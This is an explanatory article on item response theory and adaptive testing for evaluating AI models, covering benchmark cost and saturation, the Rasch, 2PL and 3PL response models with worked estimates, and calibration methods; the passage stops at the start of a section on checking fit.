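# Item response theory and adaptive testing for AI evaluation

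## Why not simply count the right answers?

Item response theory is a family of statistical formulas, called response models, that developed in educational testing. A response model uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Most versions also estimate how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In adaptive testing, a computer uses these estimates to pick each question based on the answers so far, so a strong test-taker soon stops seeing easy questions. Researchers have applied item response theory to AI systems since about 2016, and since 2023 some have argued that adaptive tests should replace the fixed tests that AI developers mostly rely on.

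A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a way of marking the answers, such as an answer key, a program that runs the submitted code, or a panel of other AI systems acting as graders. Every AI system being tested, called a model, attempts every item. The main result is usually raw accuracy, the share of items the model answered correctly, with each item counted equally. Anyone can compute and check raw accuracy, and it requires no theory of what the items have in common. But people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone, when it also depends on the set of items.

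The number of right answers depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard items as well as on the model. In an invented example, model A gets 95 percent of easy items right and 30 percent of hard ones. It scores 82 out of 100 on a benchmark with 80 easy and 20 hard items (76 + 6), but 43 on a new edition with 20 easy and 80 hard items (19 + 24). Model B, which gets 85 percent of easy items and 50 percent of hard ones right, scores 78 on the first edition and 57 on the second, so the ranking of the two models reverses.

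| Mix of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 82 | 78 |
| 60 easy, 40 hard | 69 | 71 |
| 20 easy, 80 hard | 43 | 57 |

Something similar happens on real benchmarks. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a broad suite of language tests from Stanford, using the published results of 37 models. They redrew its 16 core scenarios (groups of test datasets) a thousand times at random, with replacement, to simulate other equally reasonable choices by the designers. Under a different draw, the ranking, the scores and the winner were quite likely to change. Neighbouring models at the top swapped places about 22 percent of the time with HELM's own grouping of datasets, and 14 percent when every dataset counted separately. Redrawing the items inside the datasets hardly changed the overall ranking, so the results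 depended much more on the choice of scenarios than on the choice of items. Some of that dependence presumably arises because the scenarios test different skills, which correcting for difficulty would not fix.

### Cost, crowding and bad items

Evaluators have other complaints about fixed benchmarks, and cost is the easiest to quantify. According to figures that Perlitz and colleagues cite, running one model through HELM in 2022 took at least $10,000 or more than 4,000 GPU hours. Those figures are now out of date. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical suite of 35 benchmarks in the same family, gave upper bounds on the cost ranging from about $805 for GPT-4o mini to $1,806 for DeepSeek R1. Much of that money went on grading. Running Gemini 2.0 Flash through the items cost about $43, while the jury of language models that graded its answers cost $772.

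Agent benchmarks have raised the cost of testing again. They set a model a long task, such as repairing a fault in a real code repository, and the model works through many steps with software tools before producing anything to mark. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected prices from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs many agents under common conditions. A run on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, cost a median of $163. Testing one agent on all the selected benchmarks cost about $800, and the most expensive single run, on a general-assistance test named GAIA, cost $2,829. The whole leaderboard cost roughly $40,000 for nine benchmarks, with only one run per combination of model and scaffold (the software that wraps the model and gives it its tools). *EarlyEval* (2026) gives similar prices from another leaderboard.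 One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. A team that tests dozens of versions during development pays a similar amount for each test.

High cost is a reason to shorten a test, but it doesn't determine how. Perlitz and colleagues fitted no response model, yet they often cut HELM's computation a hundredfold or more with little loss of reliability.

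Benchmarks also become less useful as they age. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level observed on it. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error.

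That figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on how one estimates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the analysis. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and its first and fifth models score 90 and 87 percent. The standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points with the square root, which makes the two models look alike, but about 0.45 points with the full count, which makes them clearly different. When the researchers used the full count across their collection, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Scores do crowd together at the top, but the researchers point out that this is not always a fault, since a valid test that every leading model passes may show that AI systems can now do the task.

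Benchmarks that aren't near their ceiling also contain wasted items. An item that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't help compare them. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had 65 tasks in Ndzomga's data, and only four had pass rates between 30 and 70 percent. Raw accuracy gives those four the same weight as the rest. It also gives full weight to items with a wrong answer key, where a correct answer is marked wrong, and to items that have leaked into training data, where the model may simply have recalled the answer.

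### Ability and difficulty from the same answers

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits with tests, faced most of these problems long before AI researchers did. They start with the response matrix, a table of right and wrong answers with one row per model and one column per item. The share of right answers in a row will make a model look weak if it has attempted only hard items, and the share in a column will make an item look hard if only weak models have attempted it. Estimating a model's ability therefore requires knowing how difficult its items were, and vice versa.

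A response model avoids this problem by treating both ability and item properties as unknown. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and item properties that make the observed answers most probable. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so an AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, ignoring lucky guesses. More complex versions add the item's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. Some also add the chance that a very weak test-taker gets the item right.

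With such estimates, two models no longer need to take the same test. An evaluator can compare a model that solved half of a hard set with one that solved 90% of an easy set, provided that the items in both sets are already on a common scale. The evaluator can also skip questions that would reveal little about a model. *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing* (Song and Flach, 2021) gives the example of a student who has just failed a question and would reveal little by attempting a much harder one.

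If every model has answered every item, the simplest response model, in which items differ only in difficulty, ranks the models exactly as raw accuracy does, though it changes the gaps between their scores. The order can change only if the response model also lets discrimination vary, or if the models answered different items. A single ability scale also would not show whether model A or model B in the invented table is better. A is better on the easy items and B on the hard ones, but in the usual response models the more able test-taker has the better chance on every sound item.

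### From examinations to AI systems

Early twentieth-century testers used what was later called classical test theory, which treats a person's test score as a true score plus an error. The theory covers the test as a whole, with little on how people of different ability answer a particular item. In 1952, Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, set out a theory that tied each answer to an unobserved ability. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty, in 1960, apparently without drawing on Lord's work. In 1968, the statistician Allan Birnbaum worked out the logistic models, with parameters for discrimination and guessing, that most AI researchers now use.

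Item response theory needed computing power, so it spread only in the late 1970s and the 1980s, as personal computers reached researchers. Adaptive exams needed computers even more, because the computer has to update its estimate of the candidate's ability between questions. The GRE and the GMAT, admission tests for graduate and business schools, adopted the adaptive format.

Two papers from 2016 brought item response theory to AI, with opposite choices about who should take the test during calibration, when researchers estimate the items' properties. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) used machines. They tested 128 classifiers, which are programs that sort data points into categories, and treated each data point as an item. The classifiers came from 15 families, whereas an earlier trial had used only one type. The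 researchers also added seven artificial test-takers, including one that was always right and one that was always wrong.

When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimated the ability of a set of classifiers, the one that was always right did not get the highest estimate. The cause was a set of items with negative discrimination, which weak classifiers got right more often than strong ones. A toy dataset of 200 points had 20 such items, exactly the points to which the researchers had added noise. Under a response model, a right answer on such an item lowers the ability estimate. Once the researchers removed these items, the always-right classifier ranked first. An ability estimate can therefore be worse than a simple count if bad items are left in the test.

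Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, used people's answers to calibrate their test items. Each of the 180 items was a pair of sentences, and the task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. All five earlier annotators had agreed on the answer for half of the pairs, and one had dissented on each of the rest, which the researchers took to be harder. About 1,000 online workers labelled each half. The researchers discarded pairs that fitted the response model badly or failed to separate strong workers from weak ones, and used the remaining 124 to test a single neural network.

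On contradictions, the network got 87.9 percent of the easier pairs right and 78.9 percent of the harder ones. Yet its estimated ability was higher on the harder pairs, at 1.8 standard deviations above the average worker compared with 1.5 on the easier ones. On neutral pairs, its accuracy fell from 88 to 83 percent while its estimated ability stayed at about 0.4. On entailment, it got 96.5 percent right, but its estimated ability was slightly below the human average because the workers found those pairs easy too.

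In these real data, as in the invented example, the score changes with the items while the ability stays roughly the same. But the evidence is thin. It covers only one network and five short scales, and Lalor and colleagues computed the accuracies on a wider pool of items than the abilities. They also had to drop the whole group of harder entailment pairs because they could not fit a satisfactory response model to it.

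Adaptive selection came a little later, when Song and Flach treated whole datasets as items and types of classifier as test-takers. They wanted to train each new classifier on a few well-chosen datasets instead of all of them. They first had to rework the response models, because a classifier's performance on a dataset is a fraction, not simply right or wrong.

### The case for adaptive testing of AI

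Yan Zhuang and colleagues, mostly at the University of Science and Technology of China, made the fullest argument for moving from counting right answers to adaptive testing. For *Efficiently Measuring the Cognitive Ability of LLMs*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) took items from three online learning platforms and calibrated them on the records of human students: 15,866 on computer science courses, 107,674 taking high-school mathematics and 1,388 writing programs. They then gave adaptive tests to ChatGPT and five other language models. They reported that ChatGPT behaved like a "careless student", prone to slips and the occasional guess, and that GPT-4 reached the level of middling students. By 2025 the preprint had become a position paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with the much wider claim that AI evaluation in general should adopt the adaptive methods of human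 testing.

Zhuang and colleagues first argue that test items are not equally informative. If two models score 88 and 89 percent on a benchmark, they argue, the true gap may be larger, because many easy items can swamp the few hard ones that would show the better model's strength, or because labelling errors distort the score. Raw accuracy also gives the same credit for correct answers to questions that differ greatly in how easily they can be guessed. In their item bank, one multiple-choice question, on parent classes and subclasses in programming, had an estimated guessing parameter of 0.95, so even a student who knew almost nothing would very probably get it right. Another, on which keywords can modify a Java interface, had an estimated guessing parameter of 0.05.

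If items differ that much, a few good ones should be able to replace many. The position paper cites a 2021 study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which 50 items out of nearly 1,000 gave a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.9 with the full data. This means that about 95 percent of pairs of models came out in the same order, ignoring ties. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Kipnis and colleagues that reconstructed the scores of six well-known benchmarks from at most 3 percent of the items. The Kipnis result supports careful selection, but its support for adaptive selection is less clear because the study produced a shorter fixed benchmark that every model takes in full.

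The authors also promise that scores will be comparable even when test-takers answer different questions, because a response model places every test-taker on one scale. In the 2023 version, this was mainly a way to compare language models with students. In the later version, they discuss calibrating different AI models on a common scale and using it to spot anomalous results.

All of this depends on AI systems answering in regular patterns, as people do, a claim the position paper puts under the heading of universal laws. The paper suggests that human answers are regular because people share a biology and ways of learning. AI systems may be similarly uniform because most large language models share the Transformer architecture, learn by predicting the next token of text, and train on overlapping data. As evidence, the paper cites work by Ye and colleagues, who predicted language models' results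 on new configurations from past records and accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation. It then goes much further, suggesting that one could forecast how a future model of 1,600 billion parameters would do on a task it has never encountered.

The main problem seems to be that an item's difficulty is estimated from the test-takers who happened to answer it, so the estimate is useful for the next model only if roughly the same items stay hard. Zhuang and colleagues say that item characteristics are often specific to the group of test-takers, and that a problem can be hard for people and trivial for a language model, or the reverse. They mention the comparison of 9.12 with 9.9, which has confused language models. This casts some doubt on the 2023 experiment, which measured language models on items calibrated entirely on students. The position paper's solution is to re-estimate the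 item properties from the group being tested. That addresses the difference between people and machines, but not the chance that next year's models will differ from this year's.

The position paper raises a version of this doubt in a passage on alternative views. It describes validating psychometric methods on AI as an unsolved challenge, and leaves open whether the principles carry over in full or whether a new discipline, "Machine Psychometrics", is necessary. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), which also favours bringing psychometrics into AI evaluation, is more specific about what could go wrong. Nobody knows which human traits AI systems represent, or whether those traits influence their behaviour as they do in people, so an item that indicates one ability in a person may indicate something else in a machine. According to the paper, evaluators will probably have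 to build new tests for AI systems as well as adapt old ones.

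## How does item response theory turn answers into an ability estimate?

Three response models are in common use, each a formula for the chance that an AI model answers an item correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, presents them in order of complexity. Each one after the first adds one more property of the item.

The Rasch model contains only the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

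P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model has a 50 percent chance of answering an item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The chance is 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent at two units above, and 27 percent at one unit below. The odds of success are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Their logarithm is ability minus difficulty, θ − b, so the unit of the scale is called the logit. If one model is one logit more able than another, its odds of success are about 2.7 times as high on every item.

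The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds the item's discrimination, a:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an item's discrimination, a, is 2, a model with ability one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 12 percent chance. With a = 0.5, those chances are 62 and 38 percent, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the stronger model gave it.

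The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds the guessing parameter, c, as a floor under the chance of success:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice item with four options, the guessing parameter c should be about 0.25 if weak test-takers pick at random. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn against taking the name "guessing parameter" literally for language models. A high c may also come from memorised answers, a preference for certain options, or the way the prompt is written.

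All three formulas represent a model's ability with a single number, so the abler of two models must have the better chance on every item with positive discrimination. This would not hold if one model were better at mathematics and the other at coding. A later section covers response models with several abilities.

The formulas also assume local independence, which means that once ability is fixed, a right answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. Stanford AIMS Lab lists shared reading passages and shared prompt templates as likely violations. A model that misreads a passage may fail all five questions about it, and the response model will count that one misreading as five independent pieces of evidence. Researchers can look for such clusters by checking whether answers to pairs of items are still correlated after the response model has accounted for ability.

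### From answers to an estimate

Suppose that a, b and c are already known for each item, from the answers of many earlier models. Write yᵢ = 1 if the new model got item i right and yᵢ = 0 if it got it wrong. Because the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the probability of the whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities:

L(θ) = Π Pᵢ(θ)^yᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ(θ))^(1 − yᵢ)

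This is the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is the θ that makes it largest. To find it in the 2PL, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to θ and set the result to zero. The slope of each curve is aᵢPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), most terms cancel, and what remains is short:

Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ(θ)) = 0

Moving the second part to the other side gives Σ aᵢyᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ). The left side is the model's score if a right answer to question i earns aᵢ points instead of one. The right side is the expected score of a model of ability θ with the same scoring. The ability estimate is the value of θ that makes the two sides equal.

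Suppose the two invented models from the previous section take a four-item test. Model A, which is better on easy items, gets the first two right, and model B gets the last two right, so both score 50 percent.

| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Chance at θ = 0.07 | Chance at θ = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
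| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Sum weighted by a | | | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Model A scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points, which is the expected score at an ability of about 0.07, so its ability estimate is about 0.07. Model B scores 1 + 2 = 3 points, which gives an ability estimate of about 1.19.

B got a higher estimate because the items it solved had higher discriminations, not because they were harder. If every discrimination is 1 and the difficulties stay the same, both models earn 2 points and get the same estimate, 0.14. If the discriminations are reversed, so that the easiest item has a = 2 and the hardest has a = 0.5, A ranks above B, with estimates of 0.19 and −1.06, although B still solved the two hardest items.

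Difficulty appears only on the right side of the equation, which is the same for every model that took the same items. So in the Rasch model and the 2PL, a right answer earns no extra credit just because the item is harder. In the 2PL, it earns more credit if the item has higher discrimination. If an item's discrimination, *a*, is negative, a right answer lowers the ability estimate, which explains the odd result for the always-right classifier in the 2016 study.

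When models answer different items, their ability estimates have to account for the items' difficulty. Suppose every a is 1, one model takes only items 1 and 2, another takes only items 3 and 4, and each gets one right. The first model's estimated ability is −0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because items 3 and 4 are harder on average. Adaptive tests depend on this adjustment because they give different models different items.

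### What the Rasch model does to raw accuracy

In the Rasch model every right answer earns one point, and the number of right answers is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the information the answers give about ability. Stanford AIMS Lab also proves a converse. If the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, through a rising curve, and the raw count is sufficient, then the response model must be the Rasch model. The chapter concludes that reporting average scores is justified only where the Rasch model fits. That holds when accuracy is used to estimate an underlying ability, but it seems too strong to me as a rule for all uses of accuracy, because "this model solved 83 percent of these tasks" is true whichever response model fits.

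If all the items have a difficulty of zero, the Rasch model's ability estimate is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Moving from 88 to 89 percent then adds 0.10 logits, and moving from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.70. This widens the gaps between the top models on a nearly saturated benchmark, but the uncertainty grows too. On 100 such items, the standard error of the estimate is 0.2 at 50 percent and about 1.0 at 99 percent, so the gap of 0.70 is smaller than the standard error at 99 percent. At 100 percent there is no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better.

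### What guessing changes

In the 3PL the points for a right answer are no longer fixed. Write S(θ) for the 2PL part of the formula, the chance of success before adding the floor. Differentiating the likelihood as before gives

Σ wᵢ(θ)(yᵢ − Pᵢ(θ)) = 0, where wᵢ(θ) = aᵢSᵢ(θ) / Pᵢ(θ)

If a model knows the answer with probability S and otherwise guesses with probability c of success, S/P is the probability that a right answer came from knowledge. With a floor of 0.25, item 4 of the example has a weight of 1.99 for a model with an ability of 3, close to the full discrimination of 2. The weight falls to 1.6 at an ability of 1 and to 0.14 at −1, where a right answer is almost certainly luck.

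If all four items have the same 25 percent guessing floor, model B's record looks like guessing, because it failed the easy items and passed the hard ones. The best estimate that credits B with any real ability is about 0.44, which gives its answers a probability of 1.9 percent. A model that guesses every time would produce them with a probability of 3.5 percent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25). Maximum likelihood therefore places B at the bottom of the scale and A at −0.29.

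Software usually prevents such extremes with a prior, an assumption about how abilities are distributed before any answers come in. If the prior is a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the ability estimate is the mean of that distribution after it is updated on the answers, B's estimate is about 0.7 higher than A's in the 2PL but only about 0.1 higher in the 3PL.

In the 3PL, an item's weight does depend on its difficulty. If two items have the same a and c, the harder one has the lower weight at every ability, which is the opposite of what people tend to expect.

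Neither formula is clearly better for AI systems. Li and colleagues compared the 2PL and the 3PL on five benchmarks, checking how closely short adaptive tests reproduced the ability estimated from all the items. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, the 3PL had the smaller error throughout. Results on the other four benchmarks were mixed. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the 2PL had the smaller error at the strictest setting (0.121 against 0.155) but needed an average of 198 items, compared with 70 for the 3PL.

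### Equal accuracy, different ability

Li and colleagues built an adaptive testing system called ATLAS and calibrated it on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. In their main example, two models both scored 0.833 on WinoGrande but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. When the researchers sorted the items into ten difficulty levels, the model with the higher estimate did better on levels six to nine, and the other did better on levels one to four.

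They give two explanations for the gap, and the worked example supports only the first. The first is that the harder items were also more discriminating, which would produce exactly this gap. The second is that success on hard items is strong evidence of ability, while success on easy items is expected. As a general rule, this is wrong for models that answered the same items. If the items had equal discriminations and floors, the 3PL would have given the model that did better on the hard items a lower ability estimate. The gap must come from differences between the items in discrimination (a) or floor (c), so it is only as reliable as the estimates of those two parameters.

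Noise in the answers is an unlikely cause, because these abilities were estimated from the whole bank of 1,045 WinoGrande items, and ATLAS needed only 70 on average to reach a standard error of 0.1. But that standard error is calculated assuming the response model and its item parameters are correct.

The other headline finding is that 23 percent of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, moved more than 10 places when ability replaced accuracy. Ten places is a small move in a list of more than 3,000 models. Spread over 100 percentage points, the list averages at least 30 models per point, so ten places correspond to a third of a point or less. The standard error of raw accuracy on the 1,306 GSM8K items is about 1.4 points for a model that gets half of them right. Ability and accuracy also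 correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Many of these moves are probably within the noise of either ranking.

### Is a changed ranking a better one?

Li and colleagues tested whether ranking models by ability instead of accuracy did more than reshuffle them. They split each benchmark at random into two halves, ranked the models on each half and compared the two rankings, repeating this ten times. On all five benchmarks, the two halves agreed more closely when models were ranked by ability. The rank correlation rose from 0.943 with accuracy to 0.981 with ability on WinoGrande, but only from 0.994 to 0.996 on HellaSwag.

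This is decent evidence that the weights remove noise, but weaker evidence that the weighted scores measure the right thing. An item gets a high discrimination when results on it correlate with results on the other items, so giving such items more weight tends to make scores on two halves of the same benchmark agree.

Comparisons across benchmarks are more convincing. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on GSM8K with those on the elementary mathematics section of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The correlation rose from 0.504 when models were ranked by accuracy to 0.738 when they were ranked by estimated ability. Between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry sections, it rose from 0.439 to 0.904. These gains are large for a reweighting of the same answers, but they come from two pairs of tests. The two chemistry tests also share a format, and skill with that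 format could account for part of the agreement.

In other MMLU data, the weights affected model families differently. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted a 2PL to each subject, using the probability that each model assigned to the correct option. When they plotted ability against the plain average of those probabilities for high-school government and politics, the points fell into several curved bands. One band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral, a family of open-weight models. Models with the same average could therefore differ in estimated ability.

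When Takayama and Shimizu weighted the average by discrimination, the bands nearly merged into one curve. They point out that the estimating equation makes the ability estimate agree with the weighted average, so the merging is not evidence of an underlying similarity between the families.

The weights can also exclude much of a test from the ability estimate. In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, so answering them correctly added nothing to the estimate. The remaining questions were hard, with a median difficulty of 2.3. These questions may be poor measures of mathematical skill, or they may measure a skill that few of the models in the data had, and the response model treats both cases the same way.

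Whether the new ranking is better therefore depends on whether the items measure a single ability. If they do, the weighted score is more precise than raw accuracy, which wastes information. If they test several skills, the weights favour whatever most of the items have in common and whatever the calibrating models happened to differ on. Twenty items on a rare but important skill may then hardly affect the score. Raw accuracy also has an arbitrary weighting, but the evaluator chose it and can see it.

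### The standard error, the zero and the unit

An ability estimate comes with a standard error, which depends on the Fisher information in the answers. In the 2PL, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), so it grows with the square of the discrimination a and is greatest when P, the model's chance of answering correctly, is one half. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total.

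For the four-item test, the standard errors are 0.99 for model A and 0.84 for model B. The two ability estimates differ by 1.12, but the standard error of that difference is 1.30, so the test can't establish which model is better. A test with 25 times as many items of the same kind would have standard errors one-fifth as large.

Such figures usually overstate precision. They assume that the item parameters are exact, although those are also estimates, and that clustered items provide independent evidence.

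The zero and unit of the ability scale are arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from every ability and every difficulty leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Whoever fits the response model therefore has to choose the scale, usually by giving the calibrating models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Takayama and Shimizu did this separately for each MMLU subject, so an ability of 1 in psychology is not comparable to an ability of 1 in algebra.

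An ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the models used for calibration. If an evaluator recalibrates on a newer group whose mean was 1 and whose standard deviation was 0.5 on the old scale, the same model's ability becomes 0.4, though the model itself has not changed. Ratios of abilities are not meaningful, so the WinoGrande model at 1.2 is not twice as able as the one at 0.6.

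Differences in ability are easier to interpret, at least in the Rasch model, where a gap of one logit has the same effect on the odds of success for every item. In the 2PL, the effect depends on the item's discrimination. Repeated testing of AI systems can show which description is closer. A person who has seen a question can't answer it afresh, but as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, an evaluator can give a language model the same item many times in separate sessions and estimate its chance of success directly. If the gap in log odds between two language models varies from item to item by more than sampling error, the Rasch model is wrong for those items.

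### Beyond right and wrong

When an evaluation records more than right or wrong answers, the simplest extension replaces y with q, the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, giving Σ aᵢ(qᵢ − Pᵢ(θ)) = 0. This distinguishes a right answer with a probability of 0.9 from one with a probability of 0.4. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, probabilities gave more precise ability estimates than right-or-wrong answers from the same number of items. The simulations assumed that both kinds of response have the same average. That assumption did not hold in real data, where right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates for the 22 models with both kinds of record. Many providers don't disclose these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering may not have a single probability to record.

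Summaries and translations usually get a score between 0 and 1. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) use the Rasch curve to predict the average score, P, instead of the chance of success. Scores vary around P with variance kP(1 − P), where k is a single noise level for each combination of dataset and scoring method. When k = 1, the scores are as noisy as right-or-wrong answers, and a lower k makes each item more informative. The researchers model this variation with a normal distribution, which simplifies the formulas, and accept that it allows scores below 0 or above 1.

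Reasoning length is a more contentious addition. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give each model a second trait for how briefly it reasons and estimate how that trait correlates with ability. On four mathematics benchmarks, more able models tended to write longer reasoning, so length helps estimate ability when there are few items. Including length also cut the average error in predicting answers to unseen questions from 0.269 to 0.183.

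On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 15 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 14. A response model based only on the answers ranked the Thinking version higher, but adding response length reversed the order because the Instruct version wrote more on average (5,922 against 5,168). A difference of one problem in 30 is weak evidence for either order. However, the correlation between length and ability describes the whole group of models and may not hold for each one. Xu and colleagues concede that some models reason at length and still get hard items wrong. A developer could raise a model's estimated ability on this measure by training it to write more, even if it solved no more problems.

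## How are questions calibrated, and how many models does that take?

Estimating ability as in the previous section requires knowing each item's difficulty and discrimination. Evaluators get these values through calibration, which means running many models on the same items and finding the values that best fit the models' answers.

Calibration starts with a response matrix. For *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) collected 168 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each covering all 500 software repairs. Each test-taker was a language model paired with a scaffold, and a task counted as failed if the agent produced no patch. Where a run's description gave an overall pass rate, Bulut checked it against the task-by-task file and found two broken files. One marked every task as failed for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported pass rate of 69.6 percent. Keeping it would have added a strong agent that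 seemed to fail even the easiest repairs. Removing both files left 166 runs and 83,000 results.

The next step is to drop items that every test-taker passed or every test-taker failed. An item that nobody solves cannot be given a finite difficulty, just as a model with a perfect record cannot be given a finite ability. In Bulut's data, 27 of the 500 tasks had no successful run, so Bulut fitted the 2PL to the other 473. A better model may later solve some of those 27 tasks, but this calibration has no parameters for them.

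In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study from independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did the same with eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They removed unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result, which cut the total from 5,255 to 5,067. On most of the benchmarks they counted refusing a harmful request as the right answer, but on OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests only look harmful, they counted a helpful answer as right.

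The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the evaluator must also set them. The evaluator can either standardise the abilities or hold some average of the item parameters constant, as Takayama and Shimizu did in their item simulations.

### Averaging over unknown abilities

Fitting would be easy if the abilities were known, since each item would then need only a curve through its own right and wrong answers. Because they are unknown, the most direct method is to estimate abilities and items jointly. The software starts with rough estimates of the abilities, fits the items, uses those items to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats. Takayama and Shimizu use a procedure of this kind and note that it may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

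Joint estimation is also biased. In the Rasch model, it spreads the item difficulties too widely by a factor of about J/(J − 1) for a test of J items, however many people take it. The excess is about 11 percent for a ten-item quiz but only 0.1 percent for a 1,000-item benchmark, so the bias matters less for AI benchmarks than it did for the short tests of early psychometrics.

The standard alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, doesn't estimate the abilities during calibration at all. It assumes that they follow a known distribution, usually a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and averages over it. The probability of model i's whole row of answers becomes

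Lᵢ = ∫ Πⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^yᵢⱼ × (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − yᵢⱼ) × φ(θ) dθ

where φ is the normal curve and the product runs over the items. The software looks for the item parameters that make the product of all the Lᵢ as large as possible. The assumed curve also fixes the scale.

R. D. Bock and M. Aitkin published the usual calibration method in 1981, a two-step procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). For a simple example, suppose ability can only be −1 or 1, with equal chances. Three items have current difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1, and a model gets the first two right and the third wrong. The probability of these results is 0.12 at an ability of −1 and 0.32 at an ability of 1. The expectation step therefore counts the model as 0.27 of a test-taker at −1 and 0.73 of a test-taker at 1.

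Adding these fractions over all the models gives the expected number of test-takers at each ability, and the expected number of them who solved each item. Suppose 100 models add up to 40 test-takers at −1, of whom 12 solved a certain item, and 60 at 1, of whom 45 solved it. The success rates are 30 and 75 percent. The maximisation step fits a 2PL curve through those two points, which gives a discrimination of 0.97 and a difficulty of −0.13. Once every item has new parameters, the software recomputes the fractions and repeats the process until the values stop changing. Real programs use dozens of ability points instead of two.

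Researchers also use other estimators, mostly for large or complicated data. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of abilities and item parameters, favouring those that fit the answers and the priors. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each value is, but the method is slow. Variational inference assumes the uncertainty about each value has a simple shape, such as a normal curve, and adjusts each curve's centre and width. According to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020), this is orders of magnitude faster than Monte Carlo and just as accurate. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), which compared items calibrated on people with items calibrated on neural networks, used variational inference because marginal maximum likelihood would not scale to its larger datasets.

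The newest of the three is a neural estimator that Zhou, Huang and colleagues described in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and applied to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. It is "pseudo-Siamese": it has two parallel networks that don't share weights, one for the models and one for the items.

### Checking the fit

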